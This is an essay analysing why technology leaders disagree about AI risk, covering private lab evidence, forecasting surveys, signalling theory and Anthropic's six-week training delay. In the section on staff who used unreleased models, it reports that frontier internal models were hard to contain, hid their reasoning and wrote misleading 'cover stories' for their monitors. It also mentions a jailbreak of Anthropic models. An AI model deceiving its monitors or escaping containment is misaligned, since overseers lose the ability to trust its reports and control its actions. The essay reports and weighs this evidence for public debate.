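People who saw the evidence didn't fully agree about it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. If people with similar concerns can read the same data differently, seeing it might not convince Huang.

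The public also received a somewhat more reassuring account than METR did. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of only the public version had roughly the right number but didn't know how close Anthropic thought it was to the important threshold of two.

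### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

That line comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. Anthropic could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or its rate of progress could double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did at the earlier pace. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

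On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, not about where the company's research is heading.

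Test scores measure only models that already exist, which is a good reason to consider expectations too. A company that waits for clear proof may recognise an acceleration only after it has happened. Anthropic told investors that it had made this mistake before.

However, a forecast is partly a matter of judgement, and someone who trusted trends less might expect less from the same data. Anthropic didn't say in its filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR couldn't discuss the company's forecasts for future models either.

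An outsider could come close to Anthropic's conclusion without any of this. Four days before the announcement, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, read the public version alongside Anthropic's policy. She wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. So by November, any executive could have learned from public documents in an afternoon that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but not how the company's strongest models behaved.

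### Staff who have used the unreleased models

For the Axios report of 24 November, more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. In tests, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain. The most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

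The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the labs, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

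If the sources are right, people at the labs have seen evidence about loss of control that other executives haven't. That would support the information explanation more directly than METR's findings about speed do. But the sources were anonymous, and two dozen accounts don't show how many colleagues disagree, especially since people who are alarmed have more reason to contact a journalist.

Several employees thought their own executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. So Altman and Amodei may know much more about unreleased models than Huang does, but less than the engineers who test them every day. If working closely with the models causes worry, those engineers should worry more than their bosses, and some apparently do.

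### Who else can see inside?

Pichai has the easiest access of the established executives. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so he can presumably ask to see any model the lab trains or test it runs. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic and rents it computers, but nothing public suggests that this lets him see Anthropic's unreleased models.

The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including its methods and models meant only for internal use, until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first. Under these terms, Microsoft could see some of what Altman sees, but it isn't known how much of it reaches Nadella, and the companies may have changed the terms since. Microsoft also trains its own models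 under Suleyman.

Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and supplies chips to train them. Hosting alone doesn't entitle Amazon to the results of Anthropic's internal tests, but Amazon can run the models and find problems itself. In June 2026 it told the US government about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, affecting Anthropic's newly released models. The technology blog Techdirt reported that the government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Jassy says little about AI risk in public, but his company took the jailbreak seriously enough to report a business in which it had invested billions.

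Nvidia knows how many chips the labs order, and its engineers work with Anthropic's to make Claude run well on Nvidia's hardware. Neither that work nor Nvidia's investments in the labs require them to show Huang their safety tests, and he may never have seen those tests.

In April 2026, Anthropic offered the first version of Mythos only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Security staff at these four companies could therefore see what Mythos could do to software while the public couldn't, but this showed them only a narrow part of the model's behaviour.

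| Leader | Likely access to unreleased frontier models | View of a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic's | For |
| Altman | OpenAI's | For |
| Musk | xAI's | For |
| Hassabis | Google DeepMind's | For the general direction |
| Pichai | Google DeepMind's | Unclear |
| Zuckerberg | Meta's | Against |
| Nadella | Microsoft's, and perhaps some of OpenAI's | Welcomes pacing, with conditions |
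| Jassy | Amazon's, and some of Anthropic's shortly before release | Unclear |
| Huang | Some of Anthropic's shortly before release; otherwise unknown | Against |

The information explanation fits the table quite well except for Zuckerberg, who can see everything that Meta's researchers see and still opposes a coordinated slowdown. The four supporters can all see a frontier lab's unreleased models, Nadella may have partial access and has a middling view, and Huang probably sees least.

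Zuckerberg may be less worried because Meta has been trying to catch up, and its models may not yet do the things that alarmed people at OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, he should become more worried as Meta's models improve. If Meta catches up with the leaders and he remains just as optimistic, this explanation will have failed.

Altman was warning about AI in early 2015, when he had no unreleased model to look at, so private evidence can't explain those warnings either. It might, however, explain why he and Amodei sounded more alarmed in 2026 than in 2024.

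### Why secrets should not keep people apart for long

Even if lab heads have private evidence, that alone shouldn't cause a lasting disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't keep disagreeing.

Suppose two people give a claim the same probability before they see any evidence, then learn different things and update correctly. If their new estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on, then the estimates must be equal. This holds even if neither person reveals their evidence, because each estimate already carries information about it.

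For example, suppose a lab head and a chip executive both give a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous. The lab then runs a secret test that 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones fail. Out of 100 such models, nine of the ten dangerous ones and nine of the 90 safe ones would fail, so half of the models that fail are dangerous. When the new model fails, the lab head's estimate therefore rises to 50%. The executive never sees the test, but when he hears the lab head say 50%, he can work out that the model failed, and his own estimate should rise to 50% too.

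How far the executive should move depends on how much he trusts the lab head. If he thinks the lab head would have said 50% whatever the test showed, he learns nothing and stays at 10%. If he thinks there is an even chance of that, he should move only to about 16%.

When people know each other's views and still disagree, they must therefore have started from different assumptions, distrust each other, or be reasoning badly. All three are possible here. Huang and Amodei know each other's views, but Huang suspects the lab heads of ulterior motives. Someone with that suspicion will discount a lab's warning, just as the executive in the example discounts a number he thinks the lab head would have given anyway.

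Mowshowitz made an argument similar to Aumann's after METR published its assessment. He wrote that people with inside information had already been "shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim, so he was surprised that the assessment surprised so many others. He thought they should have taken the earlier warnings as a sign of what the secret evidence contained. But it was reasonable for them to react more strongly to METR, because it doesn't sell AI models.

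The theorem also implies that Amodei should become less worried when he hears that Huang is calm, unless he has reason to think Huang's calm is uninformative. Huang has worked with AI researchers for many years and has watched engineers make many systems reliable, so his opinion is probably worth something. Lab heads who dismiss it because he sells chips are using the same argument about incentives that he uses against them.

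### Forecasters who tried to settle it

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters and experts had months to learn from each other by discussing their forecasts in teams, but the two groups still disagreed widely about AI risk at the end.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller and more intensive exchange that the institute ran in 2023. The institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, discussed it and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

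The two groups moved towards each other, but the gap between them shrank only from about 25 percentage points to about 20. They were arguing mainly from public material, so secret information can't explain why most of the gap remained. Commercial interests don't easily explain it either, because most of these people weren't running AI companies.

Different assumptions are a better explanation. The sceptics started from the fact that threats to humanity's survival are rare, and they expected people to take much longer to build AI powerful enough to pose one. The two groups were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of some very bad outcome involving AI was then 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

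The sceptics may have changed their minds about the timing since 2023. But their exchange suggests that Huang and Amodei could share everything they know and still disagree, if they began with different ideas about how quickly new dangers tend to arrive.

### The certainty trough

People closest to a technology may be less confident in it than some people further away. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate, and found that the people most confident in the missiles' accuracy weren't the ones who had worked it out. He called this pattern the certainty trough.

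People who produce the knowledge about a technology feel uncertain about it because they know how untidy the tests were and what the calculations assumed. People who use or manage the technology mostly see its results and tend to feel sure about it. Uncertainty rises again among people furthest from the technology, who distrust the institutions involved or prefer a competing technology. In MacKenzie's study of missiles, the doubters included supporters of manned bombers.

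Executives who buy, host or sell AI seem to belong in that dip. They depend on the technology and believe in it, but other people train the models and run the tests. The SharkNinja executive who wanted to let AI go "a little bit rogue" is an example of a confident buyer. Huang, who supplies the hardware, fits there too. The many AI lab employees who doubt their own safety methods also fit the pattern, because they produce the knowledge that everyone else relies on.

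Nadella and Zuckerberg fit the theory less well. Nadella's company hosts and sells AI, but he sounded less sure than Huang that the industry could look after itself. Zuckerberg is confident even though his company trains frontier models. He may be some distance from his own researchers, which could explain his confidence, but the theory would then have to explain why Amodei and Altman, who are also chief executives, don't share it.

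MacKenzie's missile engineers were unsure whether the technology worked as well as others believed. Lab heads are unusually sure that AI will become extremely powerful, and have sometimes been too sure about how soon. Their doubts are about whether they can control it. The certainty trough may therefore describe attitudes to safety methods much better than attitudes to AI's abilities.

The people who make a technology aren't always the ones who doubt it most. Myanna Lahsen reported in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that some scientists who build computer models of the climate had become too attached to their models to see the faults clearly. Scientists who worked with weather observations were sometimes better at spotting those faults.

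### Knowing the arguments

Sceptics might also lack information that is public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One of these was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of the experts said they knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

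The least concerned experts knew the fewest of these ideas. Field also asked about scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew this idea well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

However, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was fairly weak (−0.23), so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and people who cared about AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

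It is even harder to separate cause from effect, because learning about these ideas may make people worry, but people who already worry have more reason to learn about them. In a small experiment within his survey, Field gave participants one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and asked for their views again. None of the warnings clearly changed people's minds. Years of study might have an effect that a few minutes of reading can't, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments. Zuckerberg remained sceptical after hearing them from Musk over dinner in 2014.

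The survey found that the most worried experts knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could argue from this, much as Field argues from familiarity with safety concepts, that the worried experts are the ones who need to read more.

### Does closeness mislead?

In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of its staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

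Their disagreement was therefore mainly about the future, as you would expect if staff knew about better models on the way. The staff were probably right. Three months after the August poll, AI's work on the Riemann hypothesis was arguably already an achievement of that order. But people who expect AI to make great discoveries are also more likely to join an AI lab, where they spend their days with colleagues who expect the same, and either of these could also explain the staff's confidence.

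People who use AI closely can also be badly wrong about its effects on their own work. In an experiment in early 2025, METR let experienced software developers use AI tools for some of their tasks and not for others. The tools made them 19% slower, but the developers believed they had worked faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the experiment is still a reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

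In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic's staff may sincerely believe that AI is transforming their research, but their belief is weaker evidence than test scores.

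Pride in their work could lead people at a lab to overrate what they have built. Pride would explain high expectations of AI's abilities better than it explains fear of losing control, because engineers should be proud of their safeguards too. The employees who told Axios that their models may be too dangerous to release were also implying that they and their colleagues hadn't solved the problem. A shared belief is a more plausible source of error about control, since a group that expects AI to deceive people may see deception in ambiguous test results.

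So far, both insiders and outsiders have made mistakes about the pace of progress. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave that about a 6% chance on his definition. In November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model didn't seem close to replacing all its research staff, so Greenblatt may well be right about the date. But he had also expected AI to speed up progress by no more than 30% this year, and METR then found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

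## Do people in the same company, or with no stake, agree?

Pichai and Hassabis work for the same company and can presumably see the same unreleased models, so they should think alike about AI risk if leaders' views come mainly from company revenue or private evidence. People who have retired, resigned or never worked for an AI company provide a different test, because most of them have less to gain from sounding alarmed or calm.

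### Alphabet

Before 2026, Pichai said more about the dangers of AI than his remark in Paris about "missing out" suggests. Lovely quotes him telling *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that AI was more profound than fire or electricity and would one day be far more capable than anything people had seen. He also said in the interview that the harm it could do kept him up at night. The following month, Hassabis and James Manyika, one of Pichai's senior vice-presidents, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, but Pichai didn't.

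In June 2025, Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk of an AI catastrophe was "actually pretty high", but that he was optimistic because he expected humanity to unite against the danger if it became serious enough. The next month, Hassabis told Fridman that the risk was above zero and probably not negligible, but he wouldn't give a number. Pichai sounded at least as worried as Hassabis when both spoke to the same interviewer and much the same audience. His cheerfulness at the Paris summit four months earlier may therefore have had more to do with the setting than with his own views on risk.

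The two men differ more clearly in what they have proposed. Pichai's optimism depends on people recognising the danger in time to act. Hassabis wants a standards body that would test models in advance, and he backed the direction of Amodei's plan in September. Their jobs may explain why only Hassabis featured in that argument. Investors would treat a call from Pichai to slow AI down as news about Alphabet's plans, while Hassabis could speak as a scientist.

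According to several sources that Lovely cites, Larry Page, who controls Alphabet together with Sergey Brin, thinks AI could kill everyone but doesn't seem to mind. In private he has reportedly called efforts to prevent this "speciesist" and described superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution. These accounts are second-hand. If they are accurate, Page and Hassabis might agree about how likely AI is to replace humanity but disagree about whether that would be bad. Neither experience, money, inside information nor an early belief in the danger explains that kind of disagreement about values.

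Views on AI risk evidently vary widely within one company. Below the executive level, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction. He called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

### Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman is an unusually informative case because he moved from a lab to an established company. He ran the start-up Inflection AI when he signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and he joined Microsoft ten months later. In September 2026 he still called controlling superhuman AI an immense challenge, which suggests that working for a large, diversified company doesn't make people calmer about AI. But he is only one person, and his new work resembled his old work because Microsoft hired him to build AI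 models.

In his September essay, Suleyman agreed that the industry should develop advanced AI safely, but he accused Anthropic of treating Claude like a person. He thought that treating models this way made AI more dangerous, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. A year earlier, in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Suleyman (2025) had predicted that some people would become so convinced that AI systems were conscious that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He considered it a distraction to debate whether the systems really were conscious, because the illusion would be enough to cause trouble.

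This could matter for loss of control, since people who believe a system can suffer may object to switching it off. Amodei's speed limits wouldn't solve that problem, because a model that improves slowly can still seem human. Suleyman's criticism is also convenient for Microsoft, which competes with Anthropic for business customers. But he was worried about AI long before he had that reason to criticise Claude.

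Nadella and Suleyman both insist on human control and sounded fairly similar in 2026. They were further apart in 2023, when Nadella said he wasn't at all worried about AGI arriving. Weeks earlier, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, had signed the extinction statement.

Horvitz seems to have changed his mind while working at Microsoft. In January 2015 he told the BBC that he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of AI. By the time he signed the statement, he had spent months using GPT-4, which Microsoft had received from OpenAI before its release. This fits the information explanation, but Microsoft had also invested heavily in OpenAI by then, so its interests had changed too. Horvitz also may not have changed his mind completely, since someone can think a disaster unlikely and still want the world to make preventing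 it a priority.

No two leaders at Alphabet or Microsoft have disagreed in public as sharply as Huang and Amodei, but this doesn't show that a shared employer produces shared beliefs, because executives have good reasons not to contradict their colleagues. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He was describing people who build AI, so we can't infer from his account whether Huang is secretly afraid. It does suggest that lab heads may understate their worry in interviews, whereas the hype theory predicts that they exaggerate it.

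### Lab heads who aren't worried

Arthur Mensch runs the French lab Mistral, which became known for models that anyone can download. He told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that talk of AGI was about "creating God", and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. He had been close to frontier research as a researcher at DeepMind before he co-founded Mistral in 2023, and it hadn't frightened him, though he left before the models that alarmed Amodei existed.

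Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and now has his own company, has rejected the warnings for longer and in more detail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as below 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton's as 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio's as 20%. LeCun's estimate is at least a thousand times lower than the other two. The three men shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI, so a simple lack of technical knowledge can't explain their disagreement.

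Three explanations for the sceptical lab heads' views seem plausible:

- They release models openly, and rules against dangerous models would threaten that.
- Their labs are behind the leaders.
- They have made a different technical judgement about what current AI can become.

Whether a company releases its models openly explains less about its leader's view of AI risk than it seems to. In 2023, Emad Mostaque signed both the extinction statement and the letter asking for a six-month pause while running Stability AI, whose image generator anyone could download. The view could also come before the decision to release, since someone who thinks the danger is small has little reason to restrict access to a model.

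Being behind doesn't explain much either, since Musk's lab is behind as well and he supports Amodei.

Technical judgement best explains LeCun's view. He argues that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that even a cat has, and that an intelligent machine needn't want power. At Zuckerberg's dinner in 2014, years before Meta had released any large language model, he was already telling Musk not to worry. He left Meta at the end of 2025, and Alexander notes that he still says he isn't worried, which Meta's interests can't explain.

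But LeCun now has an interest of his own. His new company, which Alexander values at $3 billion, is trying to build AI that learns how the physical world works. The company would benefit if investors decided that language models were a dead end. Like Amodei, though, LeCun held his view before he founded the company it now helps.

Part of his argument is now weaker. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still understand the physical world less well than a cat does, but it is now hard to argue from that comparison that powerful AI is far away. The proof doesn't affect his argument about the desire for power, because that argument doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

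Technical judgement is a less certain explanation for Mensch's doubts about AGI, because those doubts match his company's interests and people have been asking him about AGI for only about as long as the company has existed.

Chinese lab heads are even harder to classify. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. In one from 2024, he talked about AGI as a goal and open release as more a matter of culture than of business. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the company, said at a conference in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because of jobs.

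In Seoul in 2024, the lab now called Z.AI promised in writing not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep severe risks below an agreed threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and others made the same promise. Mensch's company, Mistral, also signed it, so a signature is weak evidence of what a lab head believes.

Chinese executives also have to consider how their government will react to anything they say about slowing down, so their silence is even less informative than Jassy's. By 2023, Ya-Qin Zhang had left the presidency of the search company Baidu for a university post, which gave him more freedom, and he signed the extinction statement.

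### People with less to lose

The table lists some of the best-known people who have spoken about AI risk after leaving a technology company, along with Bengio, who has spent most of his career at a university. Most of them have some stake in the question.

| Person | Past position | Other interests | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates | Ran Microsoft until 2000 | Microsoft shares | Real but manageable |
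| Eric Schmidt | Ran Google until 2011 | Alphabet shares; early investments in Anthropic and Mistral; took over a rocket company in 2025 | Existential, mainly through misuse |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Researcher at Google until 2023 | Early investment in the AI lab Cohere | 10–20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | University professor | Founded a non-profit that works on safer AI | 20% |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI until 2021 | Founded an alignment non-profit | 46% |
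| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher at OpenAI until 2024 | Runs a non-profit that forecasts AI | About 80% |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher at Anthropic until September 2026 | Probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars | Humanity might not be here in five years |

The percentages don't all refer to the same outcome, and some have changed over time. Alexander quotes Hinton giving a range of 10% to 50%.

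Gates doesn't fit the theory well that long experience makes technology executives calm. He ran Microsoft for 25 years, and in January 2015 he wrote on Reddit that he was concerned about superintelligence and didn't understand why some people weren't. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, then wrote that July that the risks were manageable. He has therefore been more worried than Zuckerberg and calmer than Hinton. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 but kept shares, so he still has a financial stake in the company.

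Schmidt was an early backer of both Anthropic and Mistral, so his investments would give him reasons to support either side. At a *Wall Street Journal* event in May 2023, he defined existential risk more loosely than usual, as very large numbers of people "harmed or killed". He also said that anything able to kill a million people should be regulated. That November he argued at Harvard that a lead of even a few months over China could matter a great deal. Lovely points out that Schmidt has extensive ties to the military and to defence technology companies, whose interests fit a race better than a slowdown. He may also have learned from those ties what an enemy could do with AI.

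Alexander treats Hinton and Bengio as experts with no connection to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years. His departure is still good evidence, because his employer's interests had given him a reason to say less about AI's dangers. He said he left so that he could talk about them without having to consider how that affected Google.

When Kokotajlo quit OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the condition within weeks, after it became public, so he may have kept the money, but he couldn't have counted on that. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left because he thought the industry was "gambling with our lives" and hadn't grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence, according to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers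 say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. Christiano backed him, saying there was now a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

These people are strong evidence against the view that companies invented the danger to make money. Hinton and Coxon gave up well-paid jobs, and neither would earn more if Anthropic sold more subscriptions. Some of them now have a different financial interest, because it is easier to raise money for a non-profit that works on AI risk when donors are frightened. But Bengio and Kokotajlo were worried before they founded theirs. None of this shows that the warnings are correct, because people can give up income for a sincere but mistaken belief.

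The people who leave and speak out are also not a random sample of a lab's staff. Suppose 1,000 people left AI labs in a year and 20 were frightened. Journalists would interview the 20, and hardly anyone would hear from the 980 who had found better-paid work or wanted to start a company. Mensch and LeCun also left large AI labs without becoming whistleblowers.

The people who left did not all reach their views separately, either. Kokotajlo had worked for organisations concerned with AI risk before he joined OpenAI. Christiano and Amodei were the only two members of OpenAI's safety team when Amodei described it in 2017. Their agreement with Amodei is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from strangers would be.

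### What researchers in general think

A survey can include people who would never have resigned in public. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a 2024 survey of researchers who had all published in leading AI conferences or journals. According to Alexander, most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". He also reports that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

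The wording covers existential risk in general, not only extinction. The result also depends on which version of the question respondents get, which AI Impacts assigns at random. In its 2023 survey, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% across versions. The rise to "over half" in 2024 may therefore be small.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that half the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. The median answer to the extinction question was 5% on most versions and 10% on one.

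A bigger concern is that the people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. It describes its other surveys as very similar. Only 1,580 people responded in 2024, so that year's rate was probably lower unless AI Impacts invited far fewer people.

Self-selection can make a large difference to survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023.

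AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by paying respondents and telling them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed worriers can't have produced that figure. Medians were at least 5% in both industry and universities, which makes it hard to argue that company pay creates the concern.

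In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, Christiano calculated how much response bias might matter. If people who gave 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a reported share of 40% would mean a true share of about 20%. He thought a bias that large was implausible. He is hardly neutral, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The same bias would reduce a reported half to a quarter, which would still be a lot of researchers.

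Another survey from 2024 appears to contradict AI Impacts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only about 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control. On a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

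Both surveys could be right, because they asked different things. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in the distant future may still worry most about today's fraud and fake news. O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed replies from only about 4% of the people they invited.

Researchers who worked for companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. You would expect the opposite if companies were spreading fear for profit. However, most of those companies were probably not frontier labs, and the researchers answered the survey in the summer of 2024, two years before the Hugging Face incident.

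*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey, taken since the argument over a slowdown began, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some went further than Amodei, who opposes stopping.

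## Do the leaders' actions match their words?

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic promised only to let outside evaluators in. On 30 November Amodei announced steps that could cost the company much more. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. After training each new frontier model, it would wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

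These steps can be better evidence of Amodei's beliefs than an interview, but only if a leader without his fears would probably not have taken them.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative, but less so the more the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

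Suppose a lab head knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the government thinks every value equally likely. The government wants its response to match the danger, while the lab head always wants a response 0.1 higher. He would exaggerate if officials believed his numbers, so they can't rely on them. In Crawford and Sobel's model, he can credibly tell them only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If he wanted a response 0.25 higher, they would learn nothing from him. The same reasoning applies to a chip executive who wants a weaker response than the government does.

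A costly signal is an action that would burden someone who didn't hold the belief it expresses. Michael Spence's example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) was education. If studying is harder for less able people, employers can use degrees to identify able workers even if the education teaches nothing useful. A signal that burdens everyone equally doesn't help distinguish between them. A delay can work as a signal because a leader who fears AI gets a smaller chance of disaster in return for the lost sales, while a leader who doesn't fear it only loses sales.

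Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose a leader who sincerely fears AI would warn the public 80% of the time, and an insincere one 40% of the time. A warning then doubles the odds that a leader is sincere. If the sincere leader would accept a costly delay 50% of the time and the insincere one only 10%, a delay multiplies the odds by five. If the odds were even to begin with, a leader who does both is ten times as likely to be sincere as not.

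That assumes warning people doesn't itself make the delay more likely. A leader who has frightened everyone may feel he has to act, which would make the delay weaker evidence. With the same numbers, the odds for a leader who warns and then refuses a delay return almost to even.

### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

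Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Each co-founder's holding of about 240 million shares gained roughly $3.5 billion on paper, though the founders have pledged to give most of their equity away. If Amodei had known this would happen, announcing the delay would have been no sacrifice.

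He probably didn't know the shares would rise. They had fallen below their listing price the week before (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*), so a manager who cared only about the price would have taken a risk by announcing a delay to the next model. The rise also had other likely causes. Investors were looking for bargains, AI shares were rising generally, and Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

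Outsiders can't easily check that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a trick like that. This seems likely, since Anthropic has already had one prominent whistleblower. The embedded evaluators may also be able to check.

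Even a real delay could have benefited a leader who didn't fear losing control of AI. Better security keeps competitors from stealing the model, and the announcement might also win back safety-minded researchers, several of whom had recently broken with Anthropic. The delay is still better evidence of sincerity than the September essay was, but I would put its value well below the factor of five in the invented example.

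### How much time the delay buys

A company can make a large sacrifice that does little for the world. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues.

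Releasing a product six weeks late can therefore lose a company sales without doing much for safety, because the research behind the product may have barely slowed. But the small estimate also counts against Amodei's description of the delay as a large concession, because Anthropic gave up less progress than "six weeks" suggests.

The waiting period has a larger effect. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The forecasts below assume that companies apply this wait to each new model while AI does a growing share of its own development.

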